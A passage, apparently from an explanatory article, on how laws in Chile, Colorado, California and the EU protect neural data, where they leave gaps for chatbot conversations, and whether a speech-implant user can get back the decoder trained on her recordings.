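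Some governments have given brain data legal protection. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws cover. Colorado's law generally requires consent, but it covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so it might not cover a firm that used recordings only to decode words. California's law lets people limit how companies use neural data, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.

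These laws therefore do little to protect someone whose extender is a chatbot, even though years of conversations could reveal far more about her than a cheap scalp headset could. General privacy law may still protect those conversations. The AI Act also bans AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible way of doing this.

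A woman who loses her speech implant may need the decoder more than she needs privacy. EU data protection law generally lets her ask for a copy of her recordings, but it probably doesn't entitle her to the decoder a company trained on them, and the recordings alone can't restore her ability to speak.
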